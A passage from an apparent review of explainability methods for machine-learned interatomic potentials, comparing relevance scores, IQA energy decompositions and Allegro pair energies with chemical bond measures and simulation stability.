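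The range also depends on the training data. A three-layer PaiNN trained on almost all the molecules in MD22 had a range of 3.73 Å on the same peptide, while one trained on a larger system of four DNA base pairs had a range of 4.61 Å. Esders and colleagues speculate that long-range effects differ too much between molecules for one network to fit them all. If so, potentials trained on varied data may be especially poor at long distances.

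### Do implausible explanations predict failed simulations?

Esders and colleagues ran 30 simulations of the peptide with each of the five networks, three from each of ten starting shapes. A simulation lasted one nanosecond, or two million steps, at 500 kelvin. It counted as a failure if the potential energy left the range from −200 to 200 kcal/mol, which usually meant that an atom had broken away. The errors are averages on snapshots that were not used for training:

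| Layers | Energy error (kcal/mol) | Force error (kcal/mol/Å) | Failures out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 22 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 11 |

All five energy errors are well within chemical accuracy. Most of the snapshots are close to a few stable shapes, so a network can do well on them without being reliable for other shapes.

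The networks with one and two layers provide the clearest comparison. Their force errors are almost equal, and the one-layer network has the lower energy error, yet it failed 22 times and the two-layer network never did. The one-layer network is also the one whose interaction strength stopped falling at about 5 Å. (The two networks differ in size as well, with 512 and 157 numbers per atom.)

The evidence from the deeper networks is weaker. Esders and colleagues call the differences in force error between stable and unstable networks negligible, but the five-layer network has more than twice the force error of the three-layer network and more than three times the energy error. Ordinary inaccuracy may explain some of the five-layer network's 11 failures.

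The networks with and without the cosine curve provide a second close comparison. Their root-mean-square force errors were 0.163 and 0.159 kcal/mol/Å, respectively, but the network with the curve failed in 1 of 30 simulations and the one without it failed in 24. In both comparisons, the unstable network was the one whose interactions did not weaken at long distances, possibly because such a network relies on correlations between distant parts of the molecule that hold in the training snapshots but not in new shapes.

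This is a useful warning that the usual test errors did not provide. Esders and colleagues also say that networks closer to the four rules are more stable, but a handful of networks can't establish that. No single measure sorts the five versions correctly. The failures occur at both the longest and the shortest ranges, and the one-layer network's average many-bodyness, 0.70, lies between those of the two networks that never failed. All the stable versions also violated the power law.

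Esders and colleagues also chose the extreme versions because they expected them to have implausible interactions, and they set no limit beyond which a deviation puts a network at risk of failing. Someone could set such limits from these networks and use them to predict which new ones will fail. Correct predictions would show that the explanations add something to a simulation, which tests stability more directly and doesn't need them.

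### Water and methane

The measures of Esders and colleagues can't distinguish attraction from repulsion. *Peering inside the black box by learning the relevance of many-body functions* (Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version of the preprint discussed earlier. It keeps the sign of the relevance, and as in the preprint, negative relevance means that an interaction is stabilizing.

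They studied coarse-grained potentials, which replace groups of atoms with single particles, called beads, to speed up simulations. For liquid water and methane, they dropped the hydrogen atoms and put one bead at each oxygen or carbon atom. They trained PaiNN and SO3Net, which represents directions in more detail, to reproduce the forces on these beads from all-atom simulations.

The energy of a coarse-grained model includes the average effect of the missing atoms, which makes interactions among three or more beads important. The original water simulations used a standard model, TIP3P, in which molecules interact only through pairs of atoms. Any three-bead effect in the coarse-grained water must therefore come from removing the hydrogen atoms, and it represents the geometry of hydrogen bonds.

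The scores for pairs of beads were largely as expected. They were strongly positive at very short distances, where beads repel each other, and in most models they became negative near the distance at which neighbouring molecules are most common. They fell to zero at the cutoff, but Bonneau and colleagues note that the cosine curve enforces this. SO3Net's short cutoff also weakened the attraction between methane beads, so some features of the scores reflect the network's settings rather than the liquid.

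The scores for groups of three beads were close to zero for methane and much larger for water in both networks. In water, groups with the shortest distances were destabilizing. The most stabilizing angles were again about 50 to 60 degrees, which Bonneau and colleagues link to molecules in the gaps of water's tetrahedral structure.

A model without three-bead interactions provided an independent check. Bonneau and colleagues fitted a potential that depends only on the distances between pairs of beads so that it reproduced how common each distance is in the liquid. This potential also reproduced the distribution of angles for methane, but not for water. The explanations imply that three-bead interactions matter only in water, and the simpler model supports this without using relevance scores. This is stronger evidence than the agreement between the two networks, which could share the same mistake.

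SchNet, which has no vector features, did well on methane but could not fully reproduce the structure of water. This suggests that directional information matters when three-body interactions are important.

Three differences could explain why the results for PaiNN and SO3Net agreed on water while those for SchNet and PaiNN differed on nitrogen. The liquids contain only one kind of bead, so the networks can't shift energy from one element to another. The liquid networks were trained on forces in many different arrangements, while QM9 gives one energy for each relaxed molecule. PaiNN and SO3Net are also more alike in design than SchNet and PaiNN. Any one of these differences could be enough, and no experiment has separated them.

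### An error that the simulations did not show

Bonneau and colleagues also found a flaw in PaiNN's model of methane. A few groups of three beads had stabilizing scores even though two of the beads were only 3.15 Å apart, a distance at which repulsion should dominate. SO3Net did not show this flaw. Very few arrangements in the training data contain beads this close together, so adding more such arrangements might correct the error.

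The simulations of methane had looked normal because the repulsion between pairs was about ten times as strong as the mistaken attraction. So explanations can reveal errors that a simulation doesn't. An implausible interaction doesn't always make a simulation fail, which is a reason for caution about the link Esders and colleagues propose.

GNN-LRP scores add up exactly to a model's output only under certain conditions, and SiLU, the smooth nonlinear function in these networks, violates them. The scores therefore don't sum to the total energy, and Bonneau and colleagues report them in arbitrary units. Readers can compare the pattern of the scores between water and methane, but the scores don't show how many kilocalories per mole the three-bead interactions contribute. The LRP rule also favours positive contributions, which may affect the balance between stabilizing and destabilizing scores.

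Bonneau and colleagues compared GNN-LRP with a traditional method that computes the energy of a few beads in isolation and subtracts the energies of smaller groups. The traditional method gave noisy, uninformative results for pairs and groups of three. GNN-LRP analyzes the beads in the liquid, the setting the network was trained on.

### Folding and mutations of a protein

The last example is NTL9, a protein fragment of 39 amino acids. When folded, it has three strands side by side in a sheet, with a helix packed against them. Bonneau and colleagues represented each amino acid by one bead and trained PaiNN on 2.4 million snapshots from simulations that included every atom. They added fixed energy terms for bonds, angles and repulsion, so the network learned only the rest of the energy, and the relevance scores describe only this learned part.

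In the folded protein, the stabilizing pairs were mostly contacts within the sheet and the helix. In the unfolded protein, stabilizing and destabilizing pairs also appeared elsewhere. One strong contact in the folded sheet was destabilizing. It connects valine, which avoids water, with charged glutamate. This combination is also repulsive in Martini 3, a widely used coarse-grained model with hand-set interactions. The network had no beads for the side chains that make the two amino acids different, so it must have learned the effect from how the beads move.

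NTL9 can fold along two pathways. To compare them, Bonneau and colleagues subtracted the scores of the folded protein from those of a partly folded state on each pathway. On one pathway, the contacts in the helix and between the first and third strands were as stable as in the folded protein, while those between the first and second strands were weaker. On the other pathway, only the contacts between the first and second strands had formed. Earlier computational studies had found the same two pathways.

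A contact map, which lists the amino acids that touch in each state, would already show much of this. Bonneau and colleagues say the relevance scores contain far more information than contact maps. The scores do add a sign and a relative strength to each contact, but the order in which the protein folds is visible from its shapes alone.

The mutations test the network on something that the shapes don't show. To replace one amino acid with another, Bonneau and colleagues only had to change the type of a bead. They tried two changes:

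| Position | Original | Replacement | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Isoleucine, avoids water | Asparagine, attracts water | Contacts with water-avoiding neighbours in the sheet became much less stable |
| 30 | Leucine | Phenylalanine, larger | The whole helix became less stable, as did some contacts between the first and third strands |

Laboratory experiments had shown that both positions matter for the folded protein's stability. The second mutation also changed the scores of contacts that don't involve position 30, so its effect spread through the surrounding beads. A potential made only of pair energies could not have produced this change.

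These results are encouraging because the network had never seen asparagine at position 4 or phenylalanine at position 30. But Bonneau and colleagues chose both mutations expecting them to disrupt the protein, and did not include a harmless one for comparison. Almost any unfamiliar bead in a tightly packed position might lower the stability that the network predicts. A harder test would check whether the scores correctly rank harmful and harmless mutations, using laboratory measurements of how much each one weakens a protein.

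## Is there a correct division of the energy to check against?

Suppose two atoms form a molecule with 4 eV less energy than the separated atoms. The papers discussed here write this as −4 eV, so a negative number means that the molecule is more stable than its separated atoms. This is the opposite of the sign used for atomization energies so far. We can divide the −4 eV by giving each atom +1 eV and the pair −6 eV, or by giving each atom −2 eV and the pair nothing. Both divisions have the same total, so training a network on total energies does not favor either one.

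Larger molecules leave the same freedom. Write the total energy as a sum of atom terms $\varepsilon_i$ and pair terms $D_{ij}$:

$$E = \sum_i \varepsilon_i + \sum_{i<j} D_{ij}$$

Now move an arbitrary amount $c_{ij}$ from each pair to atom $i$, and $c_{ji}$ to atom $j$:

$$\varepsilon_i' = \varepsilon_i + \sum_{j \neq i} c_{ij}, \qquad D_{ij}' = D_{ij} - c_{ij} - c_{ji}$$

The total energy stays the same. In the example, both amounts are −3 eV. The amounts can also vary smoothly with the molecule's shape without changing the total. The forces on the atoms are derivatives of the total, so training on forces doesn't determine the division either.

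A chemist therefore needs a standard other than the total energies to check a network's atom and pair energies, or the relevance scores of atoms and bonds.

### Rules for dividing the electrons

A quantum-chemical calculation gives the total energy and describes where the electrons are, and one can use this description to divide the energy. But the calculation doesn't assign electrons to particular atoms. Al-Fahdi, Naik and colleagues (2026) point out in *In the age of big data and AI* that quantum mechanics does not define a chemical bond. One can also mix the occupied orbitals of a standard calculation with each other without changing anything measurable. Every division therefore needs an additional rule, and different rules give different answers for the same electrons.

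Kjeldal and Eriksen (2022), in *Decomposing Chemical Space*, showed how much atomic energies can differ between three division rules applied to QM7, a dataset of 7,165 molecules with at most seven heavy atoms. The first rule, energy density analysis (EDA), relies on the simple mathematical functions from which calculations build orbitals. Each function is centred on an atom, and EDA assigns the function's share of the energy to that atom. The other two rules first rewrite the orbitals so that each occupies a small region, such as a single bond, and then divide each orbital's energy among the atoms using a set of weights. These two rules differ in how they choose the orbitals and the weights.

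With one common set of functions, EDA gave every hydrogen atom in the dataset a lower energy than a free hydrogen atom, while both orbital-based rules gave every one a higher energy. All three divisions still add up exactly to the correct total for each molecule.

Kjeldal and Eriksen prefer one of the orbital-based rules, IBO/IAO, which uses intrinsic bond orbitals and intrinsic atomic orbitals. Its hydrogen energies fall into separate groups for atoms bonded to carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, as chemists would expect from how strongly these elements attract electrons. Its results also stayed almost the same when the researchers added functions that extend further from the atoms, while those of the other two rules changed dramatically. This stability is the better argument for the rule, because an atom's energy should not depend on a technical setting of the calculation. But it doesn't make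 IBO/IAO the only reasonable rule, and researchers have proposed others, including the alchemical scheme in *Transferability of atomic energies from alchemical decomposition* (2023).

### Interacting Quantum Atoms

Interacting Quantum Atoms (IQA) divides space instead of orbitals. It proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate the electron density, which is highest at the nuclei and falls off between them.
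2. Start at any point in space and move in the direction in which the density rises most steeply. The path normally ends at a nucleus. All points whose paths end at the same nucleus form that atom's region, or basin.
3. For each atom, add up the kinetic energy of the electrons in its basin, their attraction to their own nucleus and their repulsion from each other.
4. For each pair of atoms, add up the repulsion between the nuclei, the attraction of each nucleus to the other atom's electrons, and the interaction between the two atoms' electrons.

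With $T$ for kinetic energy, $V$ for the interactions, and the subscripts n and e for nuclei and electrons, the two kinds of term are

$$E_{\text{intra}}(i) = T_i + V_{\text{ne}}(i,i) + V_{\text{ee}}(i,i)$$

$$E_{\text{inter}}(i,j) = V_{\text{nn}}(i,j) + V_{\text{ne}}(i,j) + V_{\text{ne}}(j,i) + V_{\text{ee}}(i,j)$$

and together they make up the energy of the molecule:

$$E = \sum_i E_{\text{intra}}(i) + \sum_{i<j} E_{\text{inter}}(i,j)$$

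To compare the molecule with its separated atoms, one subtracts each free atom's energy from its intra-atomic term. The remainder is typically positive, because joining a molecule moves an atom's electrons out of their lowest-energy arrangement. In a stable molecule, the pair terms have a negative sum that outweighs these remainders. The division into +1, +1 and −6 eV in the opening example is of this type.

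*Diagnosing Latent Energy Decomposition in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials via Interacting Quantum Atoms* (Shimamura and Nomura, 2026) gives the terms for one small organic molecule. Two of its carbon atoms have energies of +5.7 and +16.9 eV, and an oxygen atom has +5.8 eV. One carbon–carbon pair has −6.6 eV, and two carbon–nitrogen pairs have −13.8 and −19.4 eV. These pair terms are much larger in magnitude than the energy needed to break a typical bond, because they don't include the energy it takes to change the atoms.

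IQA is useful as a standard because its terms add up to the total energy and cover every pair of atoms, without anyone deciding beforehand which pairs have a bond. It can also show repulsion, as a positive pair term. Its main practical drawback is the amount of computation needed to integrate over the irregular basins of every molecule.

IQA has no terms for groups of three atoms, because electric forces act between two particles at a time. A third atom still affects a pair's energy by shifting the electrons. GNN-LRP can score groups of three or more atoms. Before these scores could be compared with IQA, they would have to be divided among atoms and pairs, which can be done in several ways.

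### Breaking a bond

The bond energies in chemistry tables are usually bond-dissociation energies. For a bond between fragments A and B, this is the energy needed to break the bond and separate the fragments:

$$\text{BDE} = E(\text{A}) + E(\text{B}) - E(\text{AB})$$

All three quantities are total energies, so the result doesn't depend on how anyone divides them, and experiments can measure it. For the two atoms in the opening example, the result is 4 eV under either division.

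Bond-dissociation energies don't divide the energy of a molecule into parts. Removing one hydrogen atom from water takes about 5.1 eV, and splitting the remaining OH takes about 4.4 eV, for a total of 9.5 eV. The two bonds of water are identical, so a division among bonds should give each the same amount. But using the table value of 5.1 eV for both would give 10.2 eV, which is 0.7 eV more than the total.

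Orbital-based measures describe bonds in another way. The integrated crystal orbital Hamilton population (ICOHP) measures how much the orbitals on two atoms contribute to the sum of the orbital energies, which is not the total energy. A related quantity, ICOBI, measures bond order. The four yardsticks answer different questions:

| Measure | What it describes | Adds up to the total energy? | Depends on a rule for dividing electrons? |
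|---|---|---|---|
| Bond-dissociation energy | The cost of breaking one bond | No | No |
| IQA | Every atom and every pair of atoms | Yes | Yes, by regions of space |
| ICOHP | The strength of a bond | No | Yes, by orbitals |
| ICOBI | The order of a bond | No | Yes, by orbitals |

Even deciding whether a bond exists can be difficult. In one family of crystals, Al-Fahdi and colleagues found that an ICOHP criterion correctly detects bonds between metal atoms, which all but one of the tested geometric methods miss. But in LaRu₂P₂, a member of the same family, the ICOHP criterion indicates a bond between phosphorus atoms at every pressure tested, although other evidence suggests that the bond forms only when the crystal is compressed. A simple geometric method correctly detects the bond only under compression.

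Someone who only needs bond-dissociation energies doesn't have to divide the energy. One way is to train a model on them directly, as St. John, Guan and colleagues did in *Prediction of organic homolytic bond dissociation enthalpies at near chemical accuracy* (2020), using 290,664 calculated values from 42,577 small molecules. Another way is to predict the energies of the molecule and its fragments with a machine-learned potential, then subtract. In *Transferable Machine Learning Interatomic Potential for Bond Dissociation Energy Prediction* (2023), Gelžinytė, Öeren and colleagues used a potential trained on both fragments and whole molecules, and reached a root-mean-square error of 1.37 kcal/mol (about 0.06 eV) for carbon–hydrogen bonds in one set of molecules.

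The second way requires accurate energies for structures that many datasets lack. Luan, Nebgen and colleagues note in *Improving Bond Dissociations of Reactive Machine Learning Potentials through Physics-Constrained Data Augmentation* that even the best potentials for chemical reactions often fail to give reliable bond-dissociation energies, partly because training data for half-broken bonds are hard to produce.

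### Bond energies inside Allegro

A third way is to look for bond energies inside a potential that nobody trained to predict them. Hattori, Nakano and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling*, a preprint whose journal version appeared in *Nature Communications* in July 2026, did this with Allegro. For each pair of neighbouring atoms, Allegro calculates two edge energies, one from the surroundings of each atom. Hattori and colleagues added them to get one energy for the pair:

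$$D_{ij} = \varepsilon_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ji}$$

Allegro normally also allows a constant for each element. The researchers set these constants to zero and trained the network on energies relative to the free atoms, so the pair energies had to add up to the whole difference.

The network was trained on total energies and forces from SPICE 2, a dataset of mostly organic molecules, and its pair energies were compared with measured bond-dissociation energies. It ranked carbon–hydrogen, nitrogen–hydrogen and oxygen–hydrogen bonds correctly, with average energies close to the measured ones. It also distinguished single, double and triple bonds for pairs such as carbon–carbon and carbon–nitrogen, with energy differences of about the expected size. Energies for bonds of the same type varied by roughly 0.1 to 1 eV, probably because the bonds had different surroundings.

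A network trained on MatPES, which consists mainly of inorganic materials, gave qualitatively similar results for organic molecules. The agreement is therefore less likely to come from a peculiarity of SPICE 2.

Hattori and colleagues call the result an "emergent" ability because the training data contained no bond energies. But the network's design contributes a great deal to it. A molecule of two atoms has only one pair, so the pair energy has to equal the bond-dissociation energy with its sign reversed. In water, if the energy of the unbonded hydrogen pair is zero, each oxygen–hydrogen pair gets half of −9.5 eV, or about −4.8 eV. Its magnitude lies between the two measured bond-dissociation energies, 5.1 and 4.4 eV.

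But the design doesn't fully determine how the energy is divided. A network could give −3 eV to the two hydrogen atoms in water and only −3.25 eV to each bond, with the same total. So it is a real finding that trained networks put most of the energy where chemists draw bonds, and it fits the rise in relevance with bond order that others found in SchNet.

Hattori and colleagues also looked at how the pair energies change with more training data. For each type of bond, they plotted $D_{ij}$ against the difference between the two edge energies, $A_{ij} = \varepsilon_{ij} - \varepsilon_{ji}$, and measured the spread of the points. The spread shrank with more data, but much less for carbon–nitrogen and carbon–oxygen bonds in transition states (the highest-energy structures on the way from one molecule to another). Predictions of the energy needed to reach a transition state stopped improving with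 more data. The researchers say their analysis identifies the cause.

The evidence for this is weak. Adding the inorganic MatPES data to SPICE 2 reduced the largest network's average error for these energies from 0.58 to 0.44 eV, but scattered the points slightly more. Less scattered pair energies therefore don't always mean better predictions.

### What happens when atoms can have energy too

Shimamura and Nomura, who had also worked on the study by Hattori and colleagues, gave Allegro a second output, so that it predicts an energy for each atom as well as for each pair. IQA has the same kinds of terms, so the researchers could test whether the network would produce the IQA division by itself.

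Their data came from Transition1x, a collection of organic reactions with the structures before, during and after each reaction. They calculated IQA terms for structures with four to nine atoms and used 1,287 structures for training, 159 for validation and 165 for testing. Structures from the same reaction stayed in the same group, so the network could not do well by memorising a near copy.

All versions learned total energies and forces. Some also learned the IQA atom terms, with a weight $\lambda$ that determined how much these terms counted in training. No version learned the pair terms. The average errors on the test structures were:

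| Weight λ | Total energy (eV) | Forces (eV/Å) | IQA atom terms (eV) | IQA pair terms (eV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.082 | 12.29 | 4.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.077 | 0.46 | 2.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.084 | 0.22 | 2.11 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.118 | 0.15 | 2.06 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.177 | 0.13 | 2.02 |

Without IQA training, the atom terms were off by 12.3 eV on average. A weight of 0.1 cut this to 0.22 eV and left the force error almost unchanged. Larger weights improved the atom terms further but made the force error much larger.

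For the molecule described earlier, the first network put most of the energy on the atoms and very little on the bonds. It gave the two carbon atoms −4.9 and −5.0 eV, where the IQA values are +5.7 and +16.9 eV. It gave the two carbon–nitrogen pairs only −0.5 and −0.6 eV, where the IQA values are −13.8 and −19.4 eV. The network trained with a weight of 0.1 predicted +5.6 and +16.3 eV for the same carbon atoms and −12.6 and −17.2 eV for the pairs.

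Across all validation and test structures, the second network's pair energies had a correlation of 0.93 with the IQA pair terms. Part of this agreement follows from arithmetic. If a two-atom molecule has a total of −4 eV and each atom has +1 eV, the pair must have −6 eV. But in a molecule of nine atoms, the total and the atom terms determine only the sum of the 36 pair terms, so the network also had to distribute this sum among the pairs in roughly the right way.

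The average error for a pair was 2.1 eV despite the correlation of 0.93, which can coexist with large errors because the values range from near zero to −19 eV. Some of the error came from attractive pairs whose energies had the wrong size, and much of the rest came from repulsive pairs to which the network gave negative energies. Pairs of oxygen atoms had the largest average error, 5.7 eV, nearly all of it due to the wrong sign. Since the error in the total energy was below 1 eV, many of these errors must have cancelled within each molecule. A user who checked only total energies and forces would not have noticed them.

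The networks were also not very accurate by the usual standards. A total-energy error of 0.96 eV is about 22 times chemical accuracy, and the small training set is the likely reason. Shimamura and Nomura therefore added 22,653 structures with 10 to 19 atoms, for which they had energies and forces but no IQA terms. This reduced the total-energy error for the small molecules from 0.96 to 0.42 eV, the atom-term error from 0.22 to 0.14 eV and the pair-term error from 2.10 to 1.89 eV. (These values combine the validation and test structures.)

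They describe this larger model as about as accurate as an ordinary Allegro trained on the same structures. That is fair for forces, but the ordinary model's error in total energy was only 0.29 eV, and for molecules with 20 to 23 atoms it was 0.47 eV, against 0.71 eV for the larger model. Learning IQA terms may therefore make total energies less accurate, an effect the smaller dataset was too noisy to show. Each version also seems to have used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much the errors vary between training runs.

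### Do the two Allegro results conflict?

Hattori and colleagues found sensible bond energies in a network that learned only from totals and forces, while Shimamura and Nomura found that such training doesn't recover IQA's division. The two-atom example shows how both can be right:

| Division | Each atom | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| A network without atom terms | 0 | −4 |
| IQA | +1 | −6 |
| A network with unrestricted atom terms, one possibility | −2 | 0 |

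The first row matches the bond-dissociation energy of 4 eV exactly, but its pair term differs from IQA's by 2 eV. A network can therefore do well in one test and badly in the other. The third row resembles the result for carbon–nitrogen pairs in Shimamura and Nomura's first network.

The comparison weakens the idea that enough energy data alone makes bond energies emerge. The network without atom terms had to put the energy on pairs, and a similar network with atom terms put energy on atoms. But their training data also differed greatly in amount and kind. Hattori and colleagues found that pair energies became clearer with more data, and they used far more than 1,287 structures. Training the version with unrestricted atom terms on SPICE 2, with several random seeds, would show how much the atom terms matter. More data alone can't remove the freedom to move energy between atoms and pairs,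 but it might lead training to the same division every time.

The 12.3 eV measures the distance between two divisions with nearly the same total, so it also shouldn't be read as an error in the physics. Shimamura and Nomura similarly point out that the wrong signs for the repulsive pairs don't show that the network has failed to learn repulsion, because the repulsion may be part of another term.

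### Bonds in crystals

Al-Fahdi and colleagues made a similar comparison for crystals, using an Allegro model already trained on energies and forces from large materials datasets. They compared 5.8 million edge energies from 5,978 non-metallic crystals with ICOHP. The edge energies had a correlation of 0.82 with ICOHP and 0.64 with bond length. They conclude that the edge energies contain information about bonding beyond distance.

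The difference is suggestive, but bond length alone is a weak baseline. Bonds of the same length can be very different if the elements differ, and Allegro receives the elements as well as the positions. A formula based on elements and distance would have been a fairer comparison. ICOHP also leaves out part of the total energy, so there is no reason to expect a perfect match with edge energies that add up to the total.

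The researchers' second method was linear probing. Before Allegro calculates an edge energy, it describes the edge by a list of 1,024 numbers. The researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts ICOHP from this list, and it explained 99 per cent of the variance in ICOHP when tested on other crystals. For MACE, a network that describes atoms instead of pairs, similar formulas explained 95 per cent of the variance in each atom's summed ICOHP and 97 per cent of the variance in its charge.

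These results show that the networks' internal descriptions contain a lot of information about bonds, but not that the networks divide the energy according to ICOHP. The formula was fitted to known ICOHP values, and this fitting determined which of the 1,024 numbers it used and how. A probe for another bond measure might work equally well, and the one for ICOBI explained 98 per cent of the variance.

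Al-Fahdi and colleagues also cite the correlation between Allegro's pair energies and IQA's as evidence that such networks learn about bonding without instruction. In their summary, they correctly say that the network was not trained on the pair terms, but they omit that it was trained on the atom terms. Without that training, its pair energies were far from IQA's.

### Learning from divided energies

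If a network can divide the energy in many ways, training it on a division from quantum chemistry might help it learn a better one. Kjeldal and Eriksen tested this on QM7 by training PhysNet, a message-passing network, on both total energies and the atomic energies from their three rules. With few training molecules, the network predicted total energies less accurately than when trained on totals alone. With more molecules, the difference disappeared.

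The rules also differed in how easily a network could learn them. With the smaller set of functions, EDA had the smallest errors when there was little training data, even though it gave hydrogen energies that Kjeldal and Eriksen consider implausible. IBO/IAO started with larger errors but caught up as the dataset grew. A division that makes sense to chemists is therefore not necessarily the easiest for a network to learn.

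The atomic energies could be more useful for a different task, predicting unfamiliar molecules. In a later study, *Transferability of Atom-Based Neural Networks*, Kjeldal and Eriksen (2024) trained a network on small molecules and applied it to larger ones, with up to 17 heavy atoms. They also made four small datasets, each containing only one type of chemical group, to test how a network performs on a group that was absent from its training data.

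Before any energies were predicted, a classifier was trained to tell the datasets apart, which shows which parts of the molecules are unfamiliar. When one dataset had hydroxyl groups and the other had carbonyl groups, which bind oxygen to carbon differently, the classifier assigned every oxygen atom to the right dataset but did little better than chance on the carbon atoms. When the datasets contained small and large molecules, it mostly recognised the atoms near the centre of the large ones. Atoms near the edge have similar surroundings in both, so a network can more safely reuse what it has learned about them.

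Training on atomic energies significantly improved the prediction of local energies, but Kjeldal and Eriksen add that the training molecules must be varied enough and that the atomic energies must distinguish different chemical groups. The second requirement again makes the choice of rule important, since the network can learn little about these groups if the rule gives nearly the same energy to atoms in different ones.

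### When do the data determine the parts?

Networks trained only on totals can still agree with each other on the parts. A simple model shows when this happens and why it can be misleading. Suppose that every carbon atom has the energy $e_C$ and every hydrogen atom has $e_H$, regardless of their surroundings. If the training set contains only molecules with twice as many hydrogen atoms as carbon atoms, such as cyclopropane (C₃H₆) and cyclohexane (C₆H₁₂), the totals determine only

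$$e_C + 2e_H$$

Suppose every molecule in the training set has two hydrogen atoms per carbon atom, and the contributions of one carbon and two hydrogens sum to −12 eV. Carbon could contribute −6 eV and each hydrogen −3 eV, or carbon −8 eV and each hydrogen −2 eV. Both divisions predict the same energy for every molecule in the training set, but for propane (C₃H₈), which has a different ratio of hydrogen to carbon, they predict −42 and −40 eV. Adding propane to the training set would distinguish between the two divisions.

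Reliable atomic energies therefore require a varied dataset. But the dataset determined them here only because the model gives every atom of an element the same energy. A neural network doesn't have this restriction and can still move 1 eV from each hydrogen atom to its neighbour, as described for the aromatic rings, so adding more ordinary hydrocarbons wouldn't determine its atomic energies.

Agreement among networks thus depends on the training data, the network's design and which of several equally good solutions training reaches. SchNets trained on different parts of QM9 assigned similar energies to atoms, but this may partly reflect their shared design. SchNet and PaiNN, which have different designs, ranked interactions between nitrogen atoms in opposite ways, and neither ranking has to be wrong.

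Training several networks with different seeds, datasets and designs is still worthwhile, because any part of the division that varies from one network to the next can't serve as a measurement of the molecule. Agreement between the networks could mean that a part is physically meaningful, or that the networks share a preference.

### Convention or physical information?

One view is that any division of the energy is a convention. No experiment measures the energy of a hydrogen atom inside a molecule, and reasonable rules can even give it different signs. Al-Fahdi and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers should judge a description of bonding by how useful it is. They tested this by adding ICOHP, ICOBI and atomic charges to a network that predicts properties of crystals. The average error fell by 15 per cent for two measures of stiffness. Replacing the added values with zeros or random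 numbers removed the improvement, so it came from the information about bonds and not from the larger network.

The other view is that some divisions capture something real because their parts are stable and can be reused in new molecules. IBO/IAO gives nearly the same atomic energies when the calculation uses more basis functions. Allegro's pair energies follow the order of measured bond energies even after training on inorganic materials. Shimamura and Nomura's network, trained on IQA terms only for molecules with up to nine atoms, predicted the atom terms of molecules with 20 to 23 atoms with an average error of 0.29 eV. It could not have done this if the division changed erratically from molecule to molecule.

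The second view is right that such regularities contain information about molecules, but they don't identify a single correct division. Shifting the atomic energies by 1 eV per hydrogen atom would leave them just as stable and easy to reuse. Unlike the atomic energies, bond-dissociation energies and other differences between total energies don't depend on the convention.

As with reference values, a chemist should therefore choose what to compare the relevance scores with before looking at them. A score of −14 eV for a carbon–nitrogen bond would be close to one of the IQA values above but far too large for a bond-dissociation energy, while a score of −4 eV would be plausible as a bond-dissociation energy but far too small for that IQA value. Comparing the ranking of the scores is safer than comparing their size, since SchNet's relevance scores and Allegro's pair energies both increase with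 bond order even though the two networks divide the energy differently.

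## How can an explanation be tested against the model itself?

A chemist can compare relevance scores with bond orders, IQA terms or dissociation energies, but agreement with any of them shows only that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to the network. Suppose one network has learned that a shorter distance between two carbon atoms means a stronger bond, while another mostly counts atoms. There are four possible outcomes:

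| Explanation | What the network uses | Where the explanation puts the energy |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible and faithful | Distances between carbon atoms | More on double bonds than on single bonds |
| Plausible but unfaithful | The number of atoms of each element | More on double bonds than on single bonds |
| Implausible but faithful | The number of atoms of each element | On the atoms, with nothing on the bonds |
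| Implausible and unfaithful | Distances between carbon atoms | On the atoms, with nothing on the bonds |

Someone who sees only the explanations can't distinguish the first row from the second, or the third from the fourth. The second row is the most dangerous because the explanation hides a flaw in the network. In the third row, the odd explanation reveals that flaw, so a chemist who rejected it as implausible would miss a useful warning.

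In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) also argue that a map explaining an image model may misrepresent the model even if people understand the map. The problem also affects comparisons between models. According to *EvalAttAI* (2023), image networks that resist small changes to their inputs have more plausible maps, but researchers disagree on whether these maps are more faithful.

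### Checking against known contacts

In *InteractionNet*, Cho, Lee and Choi (2020) checked LRP scores against outside knowledge. Their network predicts how strongly a ligand, here a small drug-like molecule, binds to a protein. They trained and tested it on 4,186 complexes with measured dissociation constants, which indicate how easily the ligand and protein separate. They compared the ligand atoms' scores with the hydrogen bonds and hydrophobic (water-avoiding) contacts that standard rules find in the structure.

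The paper shows three complexes, all chosen from those the network predicted accurately. In the first, the ligand has a phosphate group at each end, but only one sits in the protein's pocket. The map highlighted that one but showed no effect from the five expected hydrophobic contacts. In the second, the highest scores went to an amine group that forms two hydrogen bonds. In the third, an oxygen atom with two hydrogen bonds scored highest, but four nitrogen atoms also had high scores, and only two of them form hydrogen bonds. The high scores of the other two contradict the paper's conclusion that only atoms in actual hydrogen bonds had positive scores.

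The network, as Cho and colleagues describe it, has no information about which end of the ligand is in the pocket. This weakens the phosphate result, which looks like the best evidence because they describe this ligand as symmetric. The network links every ligand atom to every protein atom within the cropped region, and its inputs include no positions or distances. Two atoms in matching places of a symmetric ligand should therefore get the same score. The difference in the map must come from something else, perhaps different charges or hydrogen counts for the two groups in the input data.

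The inputs also mark which atoms can donate or accept a hydrogen bond, so a high score for such an atom doesn't show that the network detected a bond. A version with no links between protein and ligand had an error of 1.379, only about 4 per cent above the full network's 1.321. The scores matched some known contacts in three selected complexes, but this doesn't show that the network used those contacts. One could test this by moving the ligand slightly away from the protein while keeping the same protein atoms in the input. With the published design, the prediction should not change.

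### Sums and random weights

The easiest test is to check conservation by adding up the scores and comparing the sum with the change in the model's output. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber et al., 2026) reports this check for a graph network that forecasts weather, using integrated gradients with the long-term average weather as the baseline. With four points on the path from the baseline to the actual input, the scores accounted for a median of 96 per cent of the change in output across 50 of the worst forecasts, but for some forecasts the sum was off by more than 5 per cent. With 64 points, the scores accounted for 99.99 per cent of the change in two forecasts for Hurricane Laura.

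These figures show how accurately the computer approximated the integral but, as with any conservation check, not whether the scores divide the total correctly.

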